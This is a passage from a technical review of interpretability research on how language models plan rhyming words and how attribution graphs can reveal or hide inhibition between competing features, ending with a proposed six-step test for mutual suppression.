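To write the second line of a rhyming couplet, a model needs a last word that rhymes, and it can usually choose from several. It outputs that word only at the end of the line, so researchers can look for the candidates well before then. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for two rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to pick its rhyme only at the end of the line.

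### Two planned words at the line break

In the attribution graph for this couplet, features at "it" activate features for its sound, which activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". The planned words have positive edges to features at the end of the second line that promote the token "rabbit". The "rabbit" features also influence the words in between by promoting comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a".

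Lindsey and colleagues tested this by steering at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the middle of the line changed as well as its end, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green" from a different poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it had an effect only at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night". But they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

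Strict winner-take-all dynamics would leave only one of the two words active. Both are active at the line break, so any competition between them had not fully suppressed either one by then. The model could still select one later, since the line can end in only one word. The two words could also inhibit each other weakly without either becoming inactive. And each feature is active at a particular layer, so an early "habit" feature would still appear in the graph even if a later layer suppressed "habit".

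Lindsey and colleagues did not report any inhibition between the two words. The features for the rhyme's sound activate both, which is enough to explain why they appear together. Suppressing "rabbit" can make "habit" the most likely word even if "rabbit" was not inhibiting it, because "habit" was the runner-up. Suppose "rabbit" has a logit of 3, "habit" 2 and one other ending 0. Their probabilities are 71%, 26% and 4%. If steering lowers "rabbit" to −1 and nothing else changes, they become 4%, 84% and 11%. The odds of "habit" against the other ending are 7.4 to 1 in both cases. If "rabbit" had been inhibiting "habit", suppressing it would also make "habit" features in later layers more active, but the published results of this test cover the words the model wrote, not the activity of those features.

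### Planning for a sound or for a word

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes the model to output that word (forward planning) and shapes the preceding words so that they lead up to it (backward planning).

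The simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the model has to choose an article that fits a noun it has not yet written. The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Where "an" was right, setting such features to zero lowered the probability of "an", and multiplying them by five sharply raised it in cases that a model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect where "a" was right.

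Hanna and Ameisen think other features detect the need for an article and raise both "a" and "an". The noun's features then only have to favour one over the other, much as the features for Jordan favoured basketball over other sports. "An" can therefore win without any feature for "a" becoming weaker.

Couplets gave a more mixed result. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with a correct rhyme. In its circuits, features at the end of the first line represented the sound to rhyme with, often with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. When the second line was nearly finished, other features caused attention heads to retrieve this sound from the first line. Until then, most of the circuits contained no feature for a particular rhyming word. A representation of the sound supports every word that rhymes, so those words don't yet have to compete.

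To change the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the old rhyme's features by −3 and added the features of a new rhyme at seven times their normal activity. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This showed forward planning. They found little backward planning, since a steered model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from a line it had written under steering than from its original line.

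Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They generated first lines for 10 rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "king" or with "night". For each family, they averaged the model's vectors at the end of 85 lines. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they added the difference between two averages to the vector $h$ at a single token:

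$$h' = h + 1.5\,\left(\bar{h}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ing}}\right)$$

With this change, Gemma 2 9B replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in a golden light". In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme had without steering. But the formula subtracts the old rhyme and adds the new one in a single step, so the result can't show whether the old rhyme was suppressing the new one. Hanna and Ameisen's steering has the same limitation.

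The two studies disagree about backward planning. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which they took as evidence that the rest of the line had led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model during their comparison, so the steering could produce the new rhyme whichever line came before it. This may have hidden a modest contribution from the line itself.

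Maar and colleagues also found the "a" or "an" effect in all 23 models. When the answer to a question was "an eye", steering at the end of the question could make a model answer "heart" instead, and it made the preceding article more likely to be "a".

Steering was much weaker when the two candidates belonged to the same rhyme family. After a first line ending in "tight", Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B towards either "night" or "light". The probability of either word changed by at most 20% in the smaller model and 50% in the larger one. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. If so, most of the open models may have no close counterpart to the "rabbit" and "habit" features in Haiku. They would have one representation for the whole rhyme family and choose the word later.

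### Where models keep the rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked whether models use the line break to store a rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with pairs of first lines that differ in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied vectors from the run on one line into the run on the other. In one successful case, a model completed the "fright" line with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the vectors in all layers at one position.

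| Model | At the last word of the first line | At the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break. But only Gemma 3 27B depended on that vector, while the others kept using the rhyme word itself throughout the second line. Finding a candidate encoded at some position is therefore weak evidence that it is competing for the output there.

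In Gemma 3 27B, the information that determines the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Before that, replacing the vector at the rhyme word changes the rhyme. Afterwards this has little effect, but replacing the vector at the line break changes the rhyme, with a peak success rate of 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of these heads put at least 95% of their attention on the rhyme word.

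To test these heads, they first changed only the vector at the rhyme word and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted those outputs into a run on the unaltered line. The rhyme changed in 57% of samples, about 90% of the 63% peak reached by replacing the whole vector at the best layer. A similar replacement of MLP outputs had no effect. These numbers are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of lines. The 95% interval for the 63% peak runs from 48% to 78%.

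This is routing, since the heads copy the rhyme from one position to another. Nothing in the experiment shows the new rhyme suppressing the old one at the line break. In a simpler version of the test, replacing the outputs of one to three heads changed almost none of the rhymes, while replacing five changed 46%. This jump may not reflect a sudden switch in the model, because Ma and Rui counted only finished rhymes and would have missed a gradual shift in its preference until the shift was large enough to change the last word.

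Other results from the Gemma models suggest that the rhyme information may not move completely from the rhyme word to the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme at the line break in both Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In the 9B model, two attention heads read the rhyme from both the rhyme word and the line break. In four couplets, giving these heads their steered outputs in an otherwise unsteered run reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next token. Gemma 3 27B still rhymed and planned well when Maar and colleagues blocked all attention to the line break but left the rhyme word available. It did much worse only when they blocked attention to both.

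Smaller models don't seem to use the line break. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 2 2B followed the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" influenced the output only when the model was about to write that word. Two groups of features seem to have combined late to select it, one for sounds and one for compulsion, which was active on phrases such as "had to grab". The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it put a comma after the name of a list because it was going to sort by the item at index 1. Suppressing features for "1" made it close the bracket instead.

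Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the whole vector at the line break, in every layer, changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. In another test, Jacopin injected a feature for a rhyming word at the line break. The model began the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. The feature made the model write the word immediately rather than plan for it.

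### Injecting a rhyme with and without suppressing the old one

If an old rhyme inhibits a new one, injecting the new rhyme should work better once the old one is gone. An earlier paper that uses Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), includes a comparison of this kind. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for an early commitment that later layers don't correct.

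In one poem, the third line ends in "about" and the model has to finish a fourth line that starts "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin subtracted the directions of two features for words that rhyme with "about" and added that of a feature for "around". At the last token of the prompt, this raised the probability of "around" from about 0.000005% to 46%. Jacopin then steered at the word "about" and measured how much attention it received from the last token. The largest change was in head L21H5:

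| Steering at "about" | Change in L21H5's attention to "about" | Total change over all 208 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Inject "around" only | −0.0035 | 0.017 |
| Inject "around" and suppress the old rhyme | −0.046 | 0.191 |

Without suppression, the head's attention changed only one-thirteenth as much. Jacopin interprets this as suppression clearing a channel that the new rhyme can then fill. This is the closest result to mutual inhibition in the work on rhymes, but it comes from a single prompt in Gemma, and Jacopin did not report a run with suppression alone. If suppression alone had changed the head's attention by −0.0425, the two effects would add up, and neither rhyme would be inhibiting the other.

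The layers of the features make that explanation more likely. The injected "around" feature is in layer 22, too late to affect a head in layer 21. One of the suppressed features is in layer 16 and could have affected it. Suppression therefore seems to cause almost all of the −0.046, although this doesn't explain the small change under injection alone.

Competition for attention would also produce this result, without any inhibition between rhymes. Before steering, L21H5 placed 32% of its attention on the word "about". If the head attends to positions that encode the old rhyme, subtracting that rhyme from the vector at "about" makes that position a poorer match, and attention shifts to other positions.

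It is also unclear whether suppression removed an active rival. In the later study, Jacopin found that both the suppressed and the injected features were inactive at the last token of the prompts, so steering there pushed the vector in two directions without turning off any active feature. The attention test steered at a different token, so this finding may not apply to it. But in the first sweep of 47 cases in Llama, 36 used injection without suppression, and in at least 29 of those the injected word's probability still peaked at the last token.

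Jacopin revised the earlier paper in July 2026, after peer review and further experiments. The second version no longer claims to have found the same planning site as in Haiku, because the effective position was the last token and the line break had no effect. It drops an analysis of active features because the data came from the wrong point in the network. It now presents its claim about the minimum depth needed for commitment as a hypothesis. It also limits the claim that only transcoder features can reveal planning to a comparison with the six other methods tested. One of those methods was steering with differences between average vectors, which Maar and colleagues used successfully for rhymes in many models.

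Jacopin also tested a rival directly. After steering had raised the probability of "around" to 45.7%, Jacopin injected a feature for "back" in the last three layers at up to twice the strength. If "back" inhibited "around", the probability of "around" should have fallen. Instead it rose to 50.9%, while "back" reached only 0.001%. This is evidence against inhibition of "around" by "back", but only in those last layers and only for a rival that never became a serious candidate. L21H5 did not react to "back", which Jacopin took as a sign that the commitment was irrevocable, but the head could not have reacted because "back" entered the network two layers after it.

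### Small changes to facts and to rhymes

Jacopin also varied the strength of steering and found a threshold for recalling facts but not for planning rhymes. For facts, Jacopin measured strength in multiples of the difference between the model's vectors for two alternatives, such as France and Germany. Below about 1.2 times this difference, the next one or two layers undid 81% of the change in Llama and 92% in Gemma. For rhymes, the shift in attention grew roughly in proportion to the strength of steering and levelled off at a strength of about 15.

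Factual recall is closer to winner-take-all. A small push towards a rival answer dies out, and only a large one can change the output. This resembles the sharp commitment to one country in the experiments with mixed words, but neither result shows that the two candidates inhibit each other. The proportional response for rhymes is evidence against the attention heads that Jacopin measured acting as a switch.

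The contrast may come partly from the different measurements. For facts, Jacopin tracked how far the residual stream returned to its original state. For rhymes, the measure was attention, and a softmax responds smoothly to small changes in its scores. The final choice of a rhyming word could still have a threshold even if the attention that leads to it does not.

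## What attribution graphs show and hide about suppression

Much of the evidence about inhibition between features comes from attribution graphs, which record how features affected one another on a single prompt. The graphs give every effect a sign, so they can show some kinds of suppression, but they are poor at showing the complete silencing that winner-take-all dynamics would produce.

### How an edge gets its sign

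Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which it compares with the residual stream to set its activity, and decoder vectors, which it writes back. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ in a later layer is the source's activity $a_s$ times a weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_\ell\, e_t$$

Here $d_{s,\ell}$ is what $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$, and $J_\ell$ is the linear map from where $s$ writes to where $t$ reads. This map includes the direct route along the residual stream and every route through attention heads. To keep the map linear, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values on the prompt. They also fix the MLP outputs in between, so that effects through other features count as separate edges.

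All the edges into a feature add up to its preactivation $h_t$. The feature is active only if $h_t$ exceeds a threshold, and its activity is then $h_t$.

Activities are never negative, so an edge has the same sign as its weight. A negative edge means the source lowered the target's preactivation on this prompt. Suppose a basketball feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of −0.6 to a football feature, so the edge is −1.2. If features for "sport" add 2.0, the football feature's preactivation is 0.8 instead of 2.0.

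The −1.2 is a net figure that could combine +0.4 along the residual stream with −1.6 through an attention head that inverts what it copies. It also covers only the direct effect. If the basketball feature also activates a "ball games" feature that adds 1.5 to football, the basketball feature raises football by 0.3 overall, despite the negative edge.

### A silenced rival drops out of the graph

By default, a graph contains only active features. The table continues the example with a threshold of 0.5 and varies the basketball feature's activity.

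| Basketball activity | Edge to football | Football preactivation | Football feature in the graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | No |

The inhibition is strongest in the last row, but the graph shows none of it because the fully suppressed feature has no node. A negative edge between two features therefore means that one inhibited the other without fully suppressing it.

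*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) gives a real example of incomplete inhibition, using attribution graphs for FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images from text. Given "a white stop sign", FLUX.1 often draws a red one. In the graph for a feature that responds to red image regions, features for the requested white have negative edges and features for the stop sign have positive ones. The positive edges outweigh the negative ones, so the red feature stays active and the graph shows the inhibition that failed to suppress it.

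This makes the number of negative edges a misleading measure of competition. A graph can have many negative edges when competition is weak and both candidates stay active, but may have none when only one candidate remains active. The lack of negative edges into football features is therefore not evidence that nothing inhibited them.

Logits have no threshold, so a likely output still has a node in the graph no matter how much other features have lowered its score. This makes suppression easier to find at the output than between features, and may help explain why the clearest inhibitory edges in the Jordan graph end at the football logit.

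### What frozen attention and normalisation conceal

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". The graph shows paths to the output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but hardly any influence from "National". The model has to skip "National" because its initial is already in the prompt. The researchers suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph does not explain.

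Attribution graphs have a similar gap when a head's attention shifts away from a candidate. The head in the earlier example adds 5 times its attention weight to a word's logit. If a signal from an earlier layer cuts its weight on "football" from 0.5 to 0.1, football's logit falls by 2. The graph shows an edge of +0.5 from "football" to its logit, which would have been +2.5 without the signal, but it shows no negative edge from the signal itself. In the names task, the graph would also omit the effect of the S-inhibition heads on later queries. The QK attributions described earlier fill part of this gap.

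Frozen divisors hide the coupling through normalisation described earlier. If two candidates have strengths $a$ and $b$ along perpendicular directions in a vector of length $n$, a small increase in $a$ changes what the next layer receives for the second candidate by

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\left(\frac{b}{n}\right) = -\frac{ab}{n^3}$$

In the earlier example, with $a=3$, $b=4$ and $n=5$, the rate is −0.096, and freezing $n$ sets it to zero. In a realistic vector, with $a=b=1$ and $n=30$, the rate is only about −0.00004, so only a very large candidate can suppress another much this way.

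The combined effect of everything the layers write can be much greater. Ameisen and colleagues note that the residual stream's length grows roughly exponentially across the layers of many models, including their own. They cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that models use this growth to discard old information. A layer can write new components at a larger scale, and the divisor then shrinks the old ones without any layer having to subtract them.

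For example, a football component of 4 in a vector of length 10 reaches the next layer as 0.4. If later layers lengthen the vector to 40 without changing the football component, the component arrives as 0.1, which may be too weak to activate the features that read it. The graph treats 40 as a constant and shows a small positive edge from football, with no negative edge from whatever lengthened the vector.

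### Ranking and pruning without signs

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers rank the nodes by influence and remove most of them. Ameisen and colleagues first replace every edge by its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. In the example above, with edges of +2.0 and −1.2 into the football feature, "sport" gets a share of 0.625 and basketball 0.375. If $M$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

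$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

Because the ranking uses absolute values, a feature that lowers its target can rank as high as one that raises it. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would leave inhibition out of the ranking. But absolute values overstate the influence of features whose effects cancel. A feature that adds 1 to the football logit through one intermediary and subtracts 1 through another has no net effect, yet both paths add to its influence.

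The ranking also places features that act on the losing candidate lower, because it weights each logit by its probability. Suppose basketball has a probability of 65% and football 5%, and each logit gets 40% of its input from one feature. An inhibitor with a share of 0.375 in the football feature has an influence of $0.05 \times 0.4 \times 0.375 = 0.0075$ along this path. An inhibitor with the same share in the basketball feature has an influence of 0.0975, or 13 times as much. Pruning is thus more likely to remove the features that suppressed the loser, which are the ones needed to study competition. A graph traced from the football logit alone would avoid this bias.

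By default, pruning keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence. It reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Hanna and Ameisen limited their graphs before pruning by calculating incoming edges only for the 7,500 most influential features in each graph, because larger graphs did not fit well in memory.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the influence scores by ablating features on 20 prompts and measuring how much later features changed. The rank correlation between influence and the absolute size of the change was 0.72. They used absolute size because influence has no sign, so the result supports the graph more on which features affect each other than on which ones inhibit others.

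### Repeated steps folded into one feature

A cross-layer transcoder can make a graph simpler than the computation it represents. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph reduced this chain to features in layer 1, which could write directly to all later layers.

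The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this exchange. If the exchange happens in the original model, the simpler cross-layer graph misdescribes the mechanism even if its output is accurate.

Mutual inhibition could disappear in the same way. In the layered example given earlier, each of two candidates subtracts 0.3 times its strength from the other at every layer. While both stay above zero, each step is linear, so three steps combine into one:

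$$a_3 = 1.27\,a_0 - 0.93\,b_0, \qquad b_3 = 1.27\,b_0 - 0.93\,a_0$$

With starting values of 1.0 and 0.8, this gives 0.53 and 0.09, the same as applying the three layers in turn. A cross-layer transcoder could reproduce the result with one early feature per candidate. Over the three layers, each feature would add a total of 0.27 times its activity to its own candidate and subtract a total of 0.93 times its activity from the other. The graph might then show one negative effect in each direction, but not the successive rounds in which the lead grew.

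Per-layer transcoders would keep the rounds separate but capture less of the model's computation. The replacement score, which runs from 0 to 1, is higher when features explain more of the paths all the way from the prompt to the output. On a test prompt about patent examiners, the per-layer graph scored 0.37 and the cross-layer graph 0.61.

### Grouped features and unexplained inputs

Published diagrams usually show groups of related features, called supernodes. To calculate the edge between a source group $S$ and a target group $T$, Ameisen and colleagues add up the edges from all the sources to each target and take a weighted average over the targets:

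$$E_{S\to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{s\to t}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

Here $A'$ is the edge weight and $f_t$ reflects how much of a target's input comes from outside its own group. If one basketball feature has an edge of +0.5 to a football feature and another has −0.5, the edge between the groups is zero. Grouping can also make inhibition look broader than it is. Suppose an "other sports" group contains football, tennis and golf features with equal weights, and basketball's edges to them are −0.9, +0.1 and +0.1. Basketball's edge to the group is −0.23, although it raises two of the three features.

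Ameisen and colleagues try to avoid this by grouping features whose later effects have the same sign. They do most of the grouping by hand, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce that work. Mazur and colleagues shrink their graphs by about a factor of ten by adding up each feature's edges over token positions, which causes the same problem. They warn that it can hide effects that cancel between positions.

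Inhibition can also come from error nodes, which represent what the transcoder missed. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show where their inhibition comes from. Suppose the football feature gets +2.0 from "sport", −0.3 from basketball and −0.9 from an error node. Three quarters of the inhibition is then unexplained. It might come from a basketball feature that the transcoder never learned, or it might have nothing to do with basketball.

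Haiku refused a request with scrambled spelling. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for that request, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. In the image generator's pruned graphs, error nodes supplied 30% of the input to image features, and identified features supplied 46%.

Better transcoders are slowly reducing the problem. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a cross-layer transcoder divide its active features flexibly among layers. With 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 over a version with a fixed number per layer. The completeness score, which gives credit for partly explained inputs, rose by 0.008.

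### Weights that hold across prompts

A feature that is silent on one prompt still has connections, so another approach is to look at the transcoder's weights directly. The virtual weight from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ measures how well what $i$ writes matches what $j$ reads:

$$V_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_i \le \ell < \ell_j} d_{i,\ell}\Big)^{\!\top} e_j$$

The virtual weight between two features is the same on every prompt, whether or not either feature is active. It covers only the direct path through the residual stream, not effects that pass through attention heads.

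The main difficulty is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so unrelated features often have large virtual weights between them. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, and many had no clear relation to games. Such weights are harmless if the two features are never active together.

Researchers can filter out interference by giving more weight to features that are active at the same time. Ameisen and colleagues call their version target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

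$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

The averages cover many tokens of text. The filter made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it handles inhibition badly.

An example with 1,000 tokens shows why. Suppose feature A has an activity of 2 on 100 tokens. Without A, feature B would have an activity of 1 on 50 tokens, including 20 of those 100. If the weight from A to B is −0.25, A lowers B by 0.5 on those 20 tokens and leaves it active. Then $\mathbb{E}[a_A a_B]$ is 0.02 and $\mathbb{E}[a_B]$ is 0.04, so the corrected weight is half the original. If the weight is −4, A silences B on all 20 tokens. The product $a_A a_B$ is then zero everywhere, so the corrected weight is zero.

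| Relation of A to the other feature | Virtual weight | Tokens with both active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens B | −0.25 | 20 | −0.125 |
| Always silences B | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Never relevant to an unrelated feature C | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The correction ranks the weak inhibitor above the complete one, and it cannot tell complete inhibition from interference.

Real weights show the same ambiguity. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Pairs with large negative weights were often never active together, which could mean that the connection is irrelevant or that it inhibits the second feature every time. Many pairs with extremely large positive weights were never active together either. Inhibition along those connections can't be the reason, so interference must account for at least some of the large weights.

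A better filter would count the tokens on which B is inactive but would be active without A's contribution. In the example, the count is 20 for complete inhibition and zero for the unrelated feature. This count is harder to obtain than TWERA because it requires B's preactivation on tokens where B is inactive.

Restricting the study to a narrow subject also reduces interference without discarding inhibitory pairs. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition problems and kept only features that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the virtual weights among these features were interpretable. A similar set of prompts about athletes could include both basketball and football features, even if the two were never active on the same prompt. Transcoders can also be built with fewer connections. The forum post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes training each feature to depend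 on only a few earlier ones and calls its results preliminary.

### The pattern that mutual inhibition would leave

Because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, no two features in a graph can inhibit each other. Mutual inhibition would instead appear as the crossed pattern described earlier, between early and late features of the two candidates:

| | To basketball, layer 10 | To football, layer 10 |
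|---|---|---|
| From basketball, layer 8 | Positive | Negative |
| From football, layer 8 | Negative | Positive |

The positive edges matter because they connect each early feature to a later feature for the same candidate. If only one of the crossed edges is negative, the inhibition runs one way. Negative edges that end at logits, like those in the Jordan graph, don't count.

A longer path would be more informative. Suppose a basketball feature in layer 8 lowers a football feature in layer 10, and that football feature lowers another basketball feature in layer 12. With weights of −0.6 and −0.4, an increase of 1 in the first basketball feature raises the second by $(-0.6)\times(-0.4) = 0.24$, provided the football feature stays active. The first basketball feature strengthens the second by weakening the football feature, which is how a lead grows in the competing accumulator. The influence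 score for this path would be positive whatever the signs of its edges, so a researcher has to recover the signs from the original edges.

A default graph can show the whole pattern only if all four features in the table are active. The best prompts to examine are therefore those on which both candidates are still active late in the network, even though inhibition has the least effect on these prompts. When basketball wins easily, no late football features may be active.

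Counts of signed edges can show whether inhibition is common, but the answer depends on how inhibition is defined. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) ablated features in models trained on data from individual cells. In one model it found 52,116 significant effects and classed 80.1% of them as inhibitory, meaning that ablating the source lowered the target. In those cases the source had been supporting the target, so this report calls them excitatory and the remaining 20% or so inhibitory. By this report's definition, the inhibitory share ranges from 11% to 35% across the paper's four experiments. These numbers come from models of biological data, so they can't be used to estimate the share in a language model. They also don't show how many effects form crossed pairs.

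Automated searches for small wiring patterns, called network motifs, could look for such pairs in many graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a tool by Michael Kenney that applies motif analysis to attribution graphs. Standard motif analysis classifies groups of three nodes by the direction of their edges. To find mutual inhibition, it would also need to account for the edges' signs, cover at least four nodes and identify which features belong to the same candidate.

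### Bringing silent features back

A researcher who suspects that a particular feature was suppressed can add it to the graph by hand. Its preactivation is still the sum of its incoming edges, even when that sum is below the threshold. Separating the positive and negative inputs then distinguishes a suppressed feature from an idle one:

| Silent feature | Positive inputs | Negative inputs | Preactivation |
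|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Suppressed | 2.0 | −1.8 | 0.2 |

Researchers can't easily tell which of the millions of inactive features to add to the graph. Comparing similar prompts can narrow the search. Lindsey and colleagues found the known-entity circuit this way, using features that were active on at least one of the Jordan and Batkin questions. To study competing sports, a researcher could find football features using a prompt about a footballer, then examine them on the Jordan prompt. This works only if the researcher already has a competing output in mind, and some of the features found will simply have nothing activating them on the Jordan prompt, rather than being suppressed.

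In the graph for a cat feature, Mazur and colleagues found a feature that responds to the word "dog" and has many negative (inhibitory) edges. They tested this suppressor on 36 images generated from prompts for a dog. Reversing its effect alone never produced a cat. Strongly suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 images, but a cat appeared in only one. Doing both, with weaker settings, turned the dog into a cat in 13. Because the settings differed, the comparison does not isolate the suppressor's effect. Still, it suggests that a suppressed candidate may need support as well as release from inhibition, since reversing the suppressor's effect produced no cats while the dog features were intact. The experiment did not test whether cat features inhibit dog features.

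Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating each active feature in turn and listing the silent features that become active, which they describe as "one ablation away" from activity. This search doesn't require knowing the rival in advance. In the earlier example, removing the edge of −1.8 raises football from 0.2 to 2.0, well above its threshold. With about 100 active features per token, a ten-token prompt would take roughly 1,000 ablations. The search would also miss features with more than one strong inhibitor. If football receives +2.0 and two edges of −1.8, removing either edge only brings it to 0.2, which is still below its threshold.

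A scoring rule can reduce the number of ablations needed. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) ranks features by multiplying how strongly the input drives a feature, how strongly active features suppress it, and how much the model's behaviour depends on it.

### Graphs with fewer frozen or missing parts

Other methods aim to include more of the model in the graph. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with many small units, few of them active at once. In February 2026, the OpenMOSS research group behind *Llamascopium* announced complete replacement models, which combine Lorsa with transcoders for the MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs have separate nodes for attention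 units and list the query and key features that contributed most to where each unit attended.

These graphs can help explain why an attention unit copied "basketball", but they are less suited to explaining why none copied "football". Attention units are sparsely active, so a unit that would have copied "football" but stayed inactive has no node, just like a suppressed MLP feature. A list of the largest contributors may also leave out the negative term that turned attention away from "football".

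Two other methods avoid learned replacements. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the original model's activations and weights to trace the signals behind each attention decision in a single forward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) builds circuits from the model's own MLP neurons, which avoids using a transcoder and introducing its reconstruction errors. On Gemma 2 models, neurons did about as well as sparse autoencoder features. But if a neuron responded to both basketball and football, it would be hard to tell which candidate inhibited the other.

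Researchers can also train models that are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are zero, so a researcher can trace a neuron's few negative connections whether or not their targets are active. The paper also introduces "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one, which could help test whether the two use the same mechanism.

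Signs need careful interpretation in such a model. Lin and colleagues describe a neuron in one trained on Python code that responds positively to the keyword "for" and negatively to the function "sorted". A negative weight from this neuron lowers its target when the input is "for" but raises it when the input is "sorted". The neuron's activation is a single number, so it can represent only one of the two at a time, even though no inhibitory edge connects them.

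## Experiments that tell mutual suppression from its look-alikes

When weakening one candidate causes its rival to gain, mutual inhibition is one of several possible explanations. Telling them apart takes a series of interventions on the same prompts. The test proposed below combines published methods, but nobody appears to have run all of it.

### A test in six steps

The prompt "Sam plays baseball in summer and football in autumn. Sam's favourite sport is" has two competing answers, baseball (A) and football (B). Both words occur in the prompt, so attention could select between them and copy-suppression heads could act on either.

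1. Choose prompts on which both candidates are live, with substantial probabilities and active features late in the network. Half of the prompts should name football first, since later positions can read earlier ones but not the reverse.
2. Find each candidate's features by comparing prompts that mention only baseball with prompts that mention only football.
3. Lower A's features in the early layers. Record the activity of B's features in later layers, and B's logit relative to control tokens such as "tennis" and a set of unrelated words.
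4. Swap the roles, lowering B and measuring A.
5. Repeat both interventions with attention patterns free and frozen, and with normalisation divisors free and frozen.
6. Vary how far the features fall, and follow both candidates from layer to layer.

Lowering a feature tied to one token should at least lower that token's logit. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) confirmed this in all eight combinations of model and sparse autoencoder that it tested.

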